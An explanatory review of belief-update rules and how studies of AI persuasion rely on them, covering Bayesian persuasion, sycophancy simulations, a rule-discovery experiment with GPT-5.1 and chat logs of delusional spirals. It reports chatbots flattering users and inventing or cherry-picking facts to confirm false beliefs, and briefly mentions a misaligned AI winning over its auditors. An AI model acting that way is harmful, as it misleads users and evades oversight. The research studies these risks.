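# How people update their beliefs, and what studies of AI influence should assume about it

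## What is a belief-update rule, and how much does the choice matter?

An update rule is a statement, often a formula, of how a person's belief changes after a piece of information. Philosophers and statisticians have long debated which rule people ought to follow, and psychologists have debated which one they do follow. The question now has practical importance because researchers want to know how far AI chatbots can change what people believe, whether or not anyone intends it. Hundreds of millions of people talk with these chatbots every week, about politics among other things (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Nobody can run a ten-year experiment on a whole population, so researchers run smaller, shorter studies and extrapolate from the results. That extrapolation depends on an update rule, even if nobody writes it down.

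Four rules come up often. Under Bayesian updating, a person gives each piece of evidence exactly the weight that probability theory assigns. Under biased assimilation, she gives more weight to information that agrees with what she already believes. Under backfire, a message moves her away from the position it supports, compared with where she would have stood without it. Under satiation, each additional message has less effect than the one before. Depending on the rule, the same ten messages can leave the same person nearly convinced, undecided, or more opposed than she was at the start.

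### Belief as a probability

People hold some beliefs more strongly than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a scholar who strongly believes she is alive, is fairly confident she will still be alive at her next conference, and is less confident that her talk there will go well. Philosophers represent the strength of a belief as a number between 0 and 1, called a credence or degree of belief. A person with a credence of 0.20 in a claim thinks it has a one in five chance of being true.

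Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide, illustrates updating with an everyday example. A traveller's friends Andrew and Betty have promised that one of them will meet her at the airport, and she has no idea which. Her prior, the probability she gives a claim before new information comes in, is therefore 0.50 for Betty. Then she sees a blue car already waiting, and the driver honks. Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to take the blue car, but Betty is four times as likely as Andrew to honk and twice as likely to be on time.

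Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the clue is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the claim "Betty is driving", the ratio is 4 for the honk, 2 for the punctuality and 1/2 for the blue car. To combine them the traveller needs odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule in its odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out along with several equivalent versions, is short:

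posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Her prior odds are 1, and 1 × 1/2 × 4 × 2 = 4. Odds of 4 to 1 give a posterior, the probability after the information, of 0.80. If Andrew usually did the driving and she had started at 0.20 for Betty, her prior odds would have been 1/4, and the same three clues would have given a posterior of 0.50. Two people who see the same evidence and follow the same rule can therefore still disagree, because they started with different priors.

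Multiplication gets clumsy over many clues, so researchers often work with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). On that scale, independent pieces of evidence add up, and a probability of 0.50 is zero. With logarithms to base 2, the blue car is worth −1, the honk +2 and the punctuality +1, so the traveller ends at +2. A given clue also moves everybody by the same distance in log-odds, wherever they start. The change in probability does depend on the starting point. A likelihood ratio of 2 takes one person from 0.50 to 0.67 and another only from 0.94 to 0.97, though both have received the same amount of evidence.

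Adding evidence in this way works only when the pieces are independent, as the statistician Good (2003) states in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*. The traveller learns almost nothing new from a second honk a moment after the first. Similarly, ten chatbot messages that all rest on one study are closer to one message than to ten. When the pieces are independent, their order makes no difference. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, use this property as part of their benchmark for judging real users.

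A message from an AI system can be treated as evidence in the same way as the honk. Its likelihood ratio is the probability that the system would send the message if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would send it if the claim were false. Someone who thinks the system would be equally likely to argue the point in either case should assign a ratio of 1 and keep their belief unchanged. Source trust, meaning how reliable and impartial a person thinks the sender is, affects this ratio, so taking it into account is part of applying Bayes' rule.

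In philosophy, Bayes' rule is a norm for how a person's credences ought to change. That people actually change their minds this way is a separate, empirical claim, and a researcher who models users as Bayesian has to defend it with evidence.

### Beliefs, attitudes and manipulation

The philosopher Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, calls belief a purely representational attitude: when we attribute a belief to someone, we attribute a view of how things are, but no particular feeling about it. Much of what AI persuasion experiments measure is not belief in this sense. For example, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, asked people whether the government should provide a universal basic income, whether they would support one of $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to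 live on. These questions measure attitudes to a policy, whereas "A basic income would lower employment" is a factual claim that evidence can bear on.

The likelihood ratio has no literal meaning for a policy attitude. People with different values may disagree about what would make a policy good, so they have no shared way to judge how probable a message would be if the policy were good. A person may also accept that a basic income would lower employment a little and still support it. Researchers who apply an update rule to attitudes are therefore treating a position on an agreement scale as if it were a probability. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) do this openly in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They ask how much a person agrees with a proposition, from 0 to 100, and model the answer as a degree of belief. Some of their propositions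 are close to factual ("Social media are making people stupid"), while others concern a participant's own decision, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one.

Assuming that people update beliefs about facts and policies by the same rule is reasonable as a first approximation, but the rules may differ. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) gave participants both fact-checking and opinion tasks, but the AI was always correct in the fact-checking task and split evenly between support and opposition in the opinion task. A difference in results between the two tasks could therefore come from the messages or from the kind of belief.

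Attitude studies also use their own units. Some report percentage points on a 0–100 scale, and others report effects in standard deviations (SD), meaning the change in the average answer divided by the spread of answers among people. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD, about half a point on a five-point scale. Converting either unit into a likelihood ratio requires knowing each person's initial answer.

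Rational persuasion also needs to be distinguished from manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" as the umbrella term for influence on a belief or action that a person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. The paper admits that the line is hard to draw in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good science on exercise and shame the client about his body in the same session. Philosophers have not settled the definition either. One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence, but *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points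 out that guilt trips and nagging are usually obvious, and most people would still call them manipulative.

An update rule describes how far a belief moves, not whether the means of moving it were fair. A listener who trusts a liar can perform a flawless Bayesian update on a made-up statistic, and a listener who hears an honest argument can give it much less weight than it deserves. To draw conclusions about manipulation, researchers have to measure what the messages contained as well as how they changed the belief.

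### Where AI influence studies rely on a rule

Researchers rely on an update rule when they extrapolate from one conversation to months of use, build simulated users, or judge which threats are serious.

Extrapolation is the most common of these, because the typical experiment is short. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a language model for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of GPT-4o, one of the models, remained. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Figures like these measure the effect of one dose and its decay, the fading of a belief change after the messages stop. They don't measure what a tenth or a hundredth conversation would add. *How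 AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* says its design could not reveal the effect of repeated exposure. *Talk2AI* (2026), which presents a dataset following 770 Italian adults through four waves of conversations, criticises treating attitude change as a single end-point.

The same measured effect can lead to very different forecasts, depending on the update rule. Suppose a person has one overt conversation a week for eight weeks, and the first has the measured effect of 0.36 SD. If each later conversation has the same effect and the effects add, the total is 2.9 SD, enough to move an average person past nearly everyone else in a bell-shaped distribution of opinion. If each conversation has half the effect of the last, the total is 0.72 SD.

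Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week arm in which a chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of basic income whenever the conversation allowed. Attitudes moved by 0.034 SD. This result does not show which of the two sums is right, because participants received much less persuasion than one full conversation a week would provide. Four in ten never encountered the topic, and the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. But the result is a warning that forecasts also depend on how many messages reach a person in ordinary life, which no update rule supplies.

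A simulated user is a formula or language model that stands in for a person in a study or in training. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) note that simulations are cheaper and faster than studies with people, and allow experiments on polarisation or the spread of information that would otherwise be impractical or unethical. But every simulated user follows some update rule. Whoever writes a formula chooses its rule, while a language model's rule is a by-product of training, and nobody may know what it is. The language models that Pohl and colleagues tested changed their stance more often than the matching humans did, and in smaller steps.

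The choice of update rule matters to anyone who uses a simulated user for grading. Moore and colleagues tested the same naive persuader on two simulated targets. A plainly prompted language model moved towards the persuader's side by 0.076, while a target built on an explicit network of beliefs moved away by 0.069. The choice of target also changed which of several leading AI models looked most persuasive.

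The remaining use is in threat models, which are accounts of who could cause harm, by what steps, and what must be true for the harm to occur. They often assume a particular update rule. El-Sayed and colleagues worry that long interactions allow persuasion in small, sometimes unnoticeable increments, which requires the increments to accumulate. If people satiate, the hundredth increment has almost no effect. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with what its user has said. Its simulated user applies Bayes' rule for a hundred rounds, and the danger the paper describes depends on evidence that keeps adding up throughout.

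Other threats need much less interaction. Hackenburg and colleagues mention an AI system with misaligned objectives that wins over the people auditing it. One conversation might be enough for that, and if so, it hardly matters how a person would respond to the thirtieth message.

### One person, four rules

Suppose a person gives a claim a probability of 0.20 and then receives a series of messages supporting it from an AI system. Each message has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is weak evidence. The simulation by Chandra and colleagues has the same ratio, because each data point has a probability of 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false.

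In natural logarithms, the person starts at log-odds of −1.39, and each message has a weight of w = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The four rules differ only in how much of that weight is added to the person's log-odds. In the table, p is the person's probability just before each message, and n is the message's position in the sequence.

| Update rule | Change in log-odds from message n | After 1 | After 3 | After 10 | After 30 |
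| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian updating | w | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.94 | near 1 |
| Biased assimilation | p × w | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.44 | above 0.99 |
| Backfire | −w/4 if p is below 0.5, otherwise w | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Satiation | w / 2^(n−1) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

In the Bayesian row, the messages are treated as independent, so each one multiplies the odds by 1.5. Ten messages multiply the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, which raises them from 0.25 to 14.4, a probability of 0.94. Thirty messages multiply the odds by more than 190,000, which raises the probability to almost 1.

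Under biased assimilation the person multiplies each message's weight by her current probability. At 0.20 she gives the first message a fifth of its full weight, so she barely moves. But each step raises her probability, so she gives the next message more weight and the steps grow. She passes 0.50 at the twelfth message and then climbs fast. In this version she always moves towards the message, but in some published formulas people can also move away. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) describes users whose tastes shift towards content they like and away from content they dislike, in proportion to how strongly they feel. The paper calls the whole pattern biased assimilation, although the movement away from disliked content is backfire. Anyone who compares studies has to check the formulas, because the same label can refer to different rules.

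In the backfire row, each message pushes the person away from the sender's position, with a quarter of its normal weight, as long as her belief is below 0.5. Her belief falls to 0.08 after ten messages and about 0.01 after thirty. A neighbour who started at 0.60 would give the same messages full weight and reach 0.99 after ten. A sender who looked only at the average of the two would see modest progress and miss that their beliefs had moved in opposite directions.

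Under satiation, repeated messages can raise a person's belief only up to a limit. The messages have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which always add up to less than 2, so together they have less effect than two full-strength messages. Two full-strength messages would raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.56, a probability of 0.36. The person's probability already rounds to 0.36 after the sixth message, and a thousand more would not change that figure.

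That ceiling depends on how fast the weights shrink. If the second message had half the weight of the first, the third a third, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total weight would grow slowly but without limit. Her belief would reach 0.45 after ten messages and 0.56 after thirty, and would eventually approach certainty. Dean and Morgenstern include a step size that shrinks in this slower way, and in their model a user who keeps receiving one mildly agreeable item still ends up fully aligned with it. A long-range forecast therefore requires knowing how fast the effects of repeated messages diminish, not only that they do.

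Researchers should worry most about confusing biased assimilation with satiation. After eight messages, biased assimilation puts this person at 0.37 and satiation puts her at 0.36. After ten, the two are still close, at 0.44 and 0.36. After thirty, biased assimilation has made her almost certain, while satiation has left her where she was after ten. A study that stopped at eight messages could fit either rule to its data, and the choice of rule would then determine whether months of exposure looked alarming or harmless.

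Measuring beliefs during the conversation would help tell these rules apart. Satiation has most of its effect in the first three messages, when biased assimilation has hardly begun. Moore and colleagues make a related criticism of persuasion research in general, that measuring a belief only before and after a conversation shows that it moved, but not when or how. Testing a single message is even less informative. Bayesian updating and satiation both give exactly 0.27 in that case, because satiation doesn't weaken the first message.

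The ratio of 1.5, the minus a quarter and the halving are round figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not estimates of how anyone responds to a chatbot. With stronger messages, the Bayesian would be convinced sooner and the satiation ceiling would be higher. With a weaker backfire, the person's belief would fall more slowly. Real people may also follow different rules from one another, so that a sample's average follows none of them.

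The rules can also be combined. Conservative updating, in which a person moves in the Bayesian direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires, amounts to multiplying every weight by a fraction. If that fraction is one half, the person in the example reaches 0.65 after ten messages instead of 0.94, and still reaches 0.99 after thirty. Biswas and colleagues review other candidate rules, including models in which people skip some of the evidence to save effort, or give extra weight to what came first or last.

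A combination of update rules can behave quite differently from the rules it combines. If a person discounts unwelcome messages, as under biased assimilation, and also tires of them, as under satiation, and the two factors are multiplied, her belief stops at about 0.23, well short of where either rule alone would take it. She gives the messages little credit while they are fresh, so the runaway growth that biased assimilation produced on its own never starts.

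## Can an AI mislead a person who reasons perfectly?

An AI can mislead a person who reasons perfectly, sometimes without lying. After thirty supporting messages, the Bayesian in the table above was almost certain of the claim, and the same messages would have made her just as certain if the claim had been false. The weight she gives each message depends on how she thinks the sender chooses his messages, and if she is wrong about that, Bayes' rule can move her further from the truth. A sender can sometimes get what he wants from her even when she knows exactly what he is doing.

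### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both kinds of error equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. They share a prior probability of guilt of 0.3, so without more evidence she would acquit everyone.

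The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness, and the law requires him to report the full result. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions by deliberately choosing a less accurate investigation, one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent.

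Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. The investigation points to all 30 of them and to 30 of the 70 innocent people, and it clears the other 40. A result that points to guilt has a probability of 1 if the defendant is guilty and 3/7 if the defendant is innocent, so its likelihood ratio is 7/3. The prior odds are 3/7, so the posterior odds are 1 and the probability of guilt is 0.5. That is just enough for a conviction, because in the model an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor prefers. The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

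The judge's beliefs are accurate throughout. She ends at 0.5 in 60 cases and at zero in 40, which averages 0.3, the same as her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this property Bayes plausibility and prove that it is the only restriction Bayes' rule places on the sender. He can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior. A sender who cared only about her average belief would therefore gain nothing, but the prosecutor benefits because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting at 0.5. He loses nothing when her belief in a defendant's guilt falls from 0.3 to zero, because she would have acquitted that defendant anyway.

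By her own standard the judge is no worse off, because she is right 70 times, just as she would have been if she had acquitted everyone. But her 30 mistakes now send innocent people to prison instead of letting guilty people go free.

This works only if the prosecutor commits to a disclosure rule in advance, the judge knows the rule, and the prosecutor doesn't falsify or hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think these conditions are realistic for prosecutors with a legal duty to disclose evidence, drug companies that must register a trial before running it, and a soft drink maker that holds a public taste test. Little's (2023) overview of formal models of persuasion likewise covers only targets who understand the speaker's strategy.

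A chatbot meets these conditions only in part. Its developer decides how it will behave before a conversation starts, which works like a commitment. But users cannot inspect the rules it follows, and it may make false statements. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a situation closer to that of chatbot users. In it, a central bank sometimes issues its honest official report and sometimes whatever a policymaker wants, and the firm that reads the message cannot tell which it has received. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender who cannot commit never gains more than one who can. That result assumes the receiver understands the situation, and many chatbot users may not.

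### A chatbot that agrees with its user

Chandra and colleagues built their simulation to study users like Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. They wanted to know whether a chatbot's agreement could do this to someone who reasons well. Their simulated user considers a claim that is in fact true, such as "vaccines are safe", and starts at 0.50. Each round of conversation has four steps:

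1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each side with the probability she currently gives it.
2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Each has a probability of 3/5 of pointing towards the truth.
3. The bot picks something to report.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that the bot uses the third step to please her. When it does, it reports whatever will most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, and invents a fact if neither of the real ones serves that purpose. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. The bot does not aim to convince her of anything in particular, so any delusion is a by-product.

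Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. The user gives each message a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so she reaches 99% once she has heard twelve more messages for the falsehood than against it.

The first user they tested is naive, meaning she assumes that the bot is always impartial. If it is, she rarely spirals, and a standard random-walk calculation with these settings puts the chance below 0.8%. The risk is significantly higher at a sycophancy rate of 0.1 and reaches 50% at a rate of 1. At that rate, the bot's replies contain no information about vaccines, and the user becomes certain of whichever opinion she happened to express first, which is false half the time. A comparison bot that invented facts at random also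 produced spirals, but fewer at every rate, so the bot's agreement with the user does harm beyond that of the false facts.

In a single round, the naive user gives too much weight to the bot's agreement. Suppose she says vaccines are dangerous, and the sycophancy rate is 0.5. The bot will support her with a probability of 0.8 if she is right and 0.7 if she is wrong. Its support therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, but she uses 1.5. In log-odds, she gives each agreeing message about three times its proper weight. When the bot contradicts her, she is correct to use a ratio of 1.5 against her claim, because only the bot's impartial mode can produce that reply.

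### Would truthfulness or a warning protect her?

As a possible remedy, Chandra and colleagues tested a "factual" sycophant, which cannot make things up and can only choose between the two true facts it has drawn. The naive user spiralled less often, but the risk still rose with the sycophancy rate and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at a rate of 0.1.

This happens because the bot selects which fact to show. If the user's opinion is false, each fact has only a 2/5 chance of supporting it, but the chance that at least one of two facts supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. A bot that always tries to please the user can therefore support a false opinion with a true fact in 64% of rounds, and the user mistakes the selected fact for a typical one. Assuming only two facts per round also makes this remedy look more effective than it would be with more facts. With ten to choose from,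 the bot would find a supporting fact more than 99% of the time, and a chatbot that can search the web has many more than ten.

The other remedy is to warn the user. An informed user knows that the bot may be sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate of sycophancy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then estimates the rate and the truth about vaccines together as the conversation continues. On average, she learns the rate. When it is high, she realises that she has no reliable source, and her belief about vaccines stays close to 0.50. She spirals much less often than the naive user at every rate, but her risk is still significantly above the baseline at rates from 0.1 to 0.5. Her risk declines from 0.6 upwards because constant sycophancy is easy to spot.

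With both remedies together, the risk is lower than for a naive user but still exceeds the baseline at rates of 0.2 and above. An informed user is at greater risk from the truthful bot than from the one that invents facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selective truth is harder to detect statistically than fabrication.

The term "ideal Bayesians" in the title of their paper describes the informed user much better than the naive one. If a person correctly understands how the sender chooses his messages, probability theory limits how often he can delude her, whatever rule he uses. To get from even odds to 99% confidence in a falsehood, she needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99. But when a claim is false, the combined ratio in its favour averages 1 over all the conversations she might have. Because the ratio is never negative, it can reach 99 in at most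 one conversation in 99, including those in which she later changes her mind.

The informed user knows everything about the rule except the sycophancy rate, so the limit of about 1% holds on average across the rates she thought possible, and her risk can be higher at some of them. The limit does not apply to the naive user. Her 50% risk comes from a mistaken belief about the bot, which she relies on each of the hundred times she correctly applies Bayes' rule. The simulation therefore shows that good reasoning is not enough, but most of the danger in it disappears once the user understands what she is talking to. A risk of 1% or less could still matter a great deal among hundreds of millions of users, depending on how far it exceeds the risk from an impartial source.

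The simulated user also has no other source of information. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds outside evidence in a follow-up model that tracks the user's log-odds continuously. The model's feedback strength is how much the bot echoes the user multiplied by how much she enjoys flattery. Below a threshold, her belief drifts back to its usual level. Above it, she settles into one of two firm convictions, and only strong, genuine evidence can change her mind. The model uses no human data, and its user is not Bayesian because her enjoyment of flattery affects what she believes.

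### Examples made to fit the user's guess

Chandra and colleagues relied on simulation. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a related result and test its predictions on people. In their model, a user tells a chatbot her current hypothesis and asks for more evidence. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the hypothesis and supply examples from the real world, and given enough of them, she would settle on the hypothesis that best fits the world. A sycophantic chatbot instead supplies examples of what she would see if her hypothesis were true, which she mistakes for real-world evidence.

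Suppose she gives hypothesis A a probability of 0.60 and its rival B 0.40, and proposes each to the chatbot with that probability. An example favours A with probability 0.6 if it comes from A and 0.4 if it comes from B. Her chance of seeing an example that favours A is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and seeing one raises her belief in A to 0.69. Her chance of seeing an example that favours B is 0.48, and seeing one lowers her belief in A to 0.50. Her average belief in A afterwards is 0.52 × 0.69 + 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.60, the same as before.

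Batista and Griffiths prove that this always happens, whatever the hypotheses and however many rounds follow. The calculation does not depend on which hypothesis is true, so a population of such users gets no closer to the truth on average. Each user still becomes more confident as examples supporting one hypothesis accumulate. In the long run, the user above has a 0.60 probability of becoming certain of A, whether A is true or false. The examples would not make her suspicious, because they arrive in the proportions she would predict from her own beliefs.

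The experiment used 557 participants recruited online and adapted a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then saw a new example from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. If someone guesses "numbers increasing by two", a chatbot can obey the true rule and reply with either 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which refutes it.

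| Examples the chatbot gave | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot, with no instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to be enthusiastic and validating but didn't tell it which examples to choose, and 11.8% of people found the rule. People using the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm every guess. Most people who saw random examples also failed, but their confidence fell sharply, so they were much less likely to end up sure of a wrong answer.

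Some of these comparisons are better supported than others. Discovery rates did not differ to a statistically significant degree between people shown examples that fit their guess and people shown examples that contradicted it. The difference between random examples and the default chatbot was large, but Batista and Griffiths had not listed that comparison among their predictions in advance. Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of the random group never giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. And a five-minute number puzzle has little in common with a political or religious conviction. The experiment mainly provides evidence about the chatbot, which by default picked examples that made people more confident but no closer to the right answer. It was not designed to test whether participants followed Bayes' rule.

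### What the chat logs add

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had gone through delusional episodes while using chatbots. A language model labelled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages as endorsing a delusion.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every such message makes later ones more likely, an effect that fades over the following turns. In the model, influence can run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each of them to their own later messages. When the researchers removed the path from chatbot to user, the model fitted the logs significantly worse. The chatbot's messages therefore help predict what the user writes next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. Chandra and colleagues assumed this feedback loop.

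In the logs, users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, half of which was gone within about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's on itself, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Their simulation leaves out this self-influence, so the simulated bot can switch to supporting a doubt as soon as its user voices one. A real chatbot that has spent an hour elaborating a delusion may carry on with it, which would make recovery harder than in the simulation.

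Mehta and colleagues could not run an experiment because inducing delusions would be unethical, so they inferred influence from the order of the messages. Some outside event could have shaped both sides of a conversation. The labels also record what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it, so the effect on messages could fade without the belief weakening.

The logs are less useful for estimating a realistic sycophancy rate. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of 19 such users, found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages by one count and more than 80% by another. Chandra and colleagues cite a benchmark that put the rate at 50% to 70% for leading models. These similar figures measure different things. The companion study counted messages that summarised the user's words, as a good listener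 might, as well as messages that told the user an idea was of historic importance. In the simulation, the rate is the chance that the bot chooses its facts to please the user.

Batista and Griffiths quote a stricter figure from the same benchmark. In 14.7% of cases, models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed. If the true rate is that low, the naive user is safer than the headline results suggest, but the informed user will find flattery hard to detect. The 19 users were also selected because things had gone badly, and about four in five of their chats were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, so we can't tell from their logs how often ordinary conversations with current systems go the same way.

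### Same evidence, opposite conclusions

All the chatbots discussed so far adapted their messages to the user, but Bayesians' beliefs can also diverge when everyone receives the same message. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two people, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger.

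In the main example from Jern and colleagues, Alice gives a probability of 0.80 to the claim that the death penalty deters crime, and Bob gives it 0.20. Each thinks that most experts hold the opposite view. Both assume that studies are usually reliable when the experts are right, but no better than a coin toss when the experts are wrong, because researchers' biases then distort the results. They read two studies, one finding deterrence and one finding none. Conflicting results are more likely if the experts are wrong, so each becomes more confident in their own view. With the probabilities used in the paper, Alice's estimate rises to 0.88 and Bob's falls to 0.12.

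If two people who reason perfectly have priors that differ only on the claim itself, the same evidence must move them in the same direction. They can diverge only if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means. Even with such a disagreement, divergence is uncommon. When Jern and colleagues generated the probabilities at random, it occurred in 5% to 12% of cases. They also say that real participants in polarisation studies may not have reasoned like Alice and Bob.

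*Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 314 adults who had to diagnose a fictional patient. The researchers arranged the medical facts so that an ideal reasoner would become more confident in the likelier diagnosis after seeing two conflicting test results. Among participants given these facts, 44.8% became more confident, against 30.5% of a control group, but the average shift hardly differed between the groups, and people polarised less than Bayes' rule required.

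The philosopher Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, objects that explanations like the one about Alice and Bob miss the most puzzling feature of political polarisation, its predictability. A student who leaves for a liberal university, for example, can often guess which way his politics will drift. A Bayesian cannot expect her own belief to move in a particular direction on average, because if she expected to end up more confident, she should already be more confident. Suppose she is 50% confident that a coin is fair and otherwise thinks it lands heads 70% of the time. After one toss, her confidence that it is fair will fall to 42% if it lands heads and rise to 62.5% if it lands tails. Weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, these average 50%.

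Dorst's solution is that people can rationally be unsure what their evidence supports, and that predictable shifts in belief are then permissible. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, defends the orthodox rule against predictable shifts. Whichever side is right, the rule is a useful check on the chatbot models. The naive user thinks she satisfies it, because she believes the bot is impartial and so expects no drift in her beliefs. An observer who knows about the sycophancy can predict that the bot's next reply will probably support whatever she has just said. When observers can forecast a Bayesian's beliefs better than she can, they know something about her source that she doesn't.

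When people disagree because their background assumptions differ, more evidence about the disputed claim may not bring them to agree. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikani and Sicilia (2026) argue that a persuader has to establish shared assumptions first, and can do so by conceding a point. In 3,051 debates on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, concession and empathy predicted that someone would revise a belief, while direct challenge and deflection predicted that they wouldn't. This pattern fits the theory but has other possible explanations. People may listen more to those who are kind to them, and a debater may find it easier to be gracious towards someone who is already wavering.

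## How closely do people follow Bayes' rule?

People usually update their beliefs in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but often by the wrong amount. In most laboratory experiments they update too little, but they update too much when the evidence is very weak, and sometimes when an AI contradicts something they felt sure of.

### Urns with known contents

Researchers can tell whether someone updated too much or too little only if they know the likelihood ratio of the evidence. In the 1960s psychologists solved this problem by using urns of poker chips. In an example by Ward Edwards, who pioneered this research, one urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. How probable is it that they came from the mostly red urn?

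Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of the mostly red urn, and each blue chip cancels a red one. The four red chips left over multiply the odds by (7/3)^4, or about 30. The two urns were equally likely at the start, so the correct probability for the mostly red urn is 0.97. Edwards reported that most people say roughly 0.70 or 0.80, a strong case of conservative updating.

In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced a more general rule that can measure such errors:

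posterior odds = (prior odds)^d × (likelihood ratio)^c

If both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. If c is below 1, the person under-reacts to the evidence. If d is below 1, she gives too little weight to what she believed beforehand, an error called base-rate neglect. In log-odds the exponents become multipliers, so someone who answers 0.75 to Edwards's question has a c of about 0.32, meaning her log-odds moved about a third as far as they would under Bayes' rule.

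The two errors can cancel out. Suppose a person starts at 0.20 and receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, which should take her to 0.50. If c is one half and d is 1, she reaches only 0.33. If d is one half and c is 1, she overshoots to 0.67. If both are one half, she reaches the correct answer of 0.50. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a review of about fifty years of experiments, therefore estimates c from problems in which both possibilities start out equally likely. Prior odds of 1 stay at 1 whatever the value of d, so any error must come from how people handle the evidence.

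Across 16 papers that used such problems, Benjamin estimates an average c of 0.20, or 0.38 in the experiments that paid people for accuracy. He concludes that people also underweight their priors, so conservative updating and base-rate neglect are both real and compatible. In the running example, a c of 0.38 would take the person from 0.20 to 0.54 after ten messages, whereas a Bayesian would reach 0.94.

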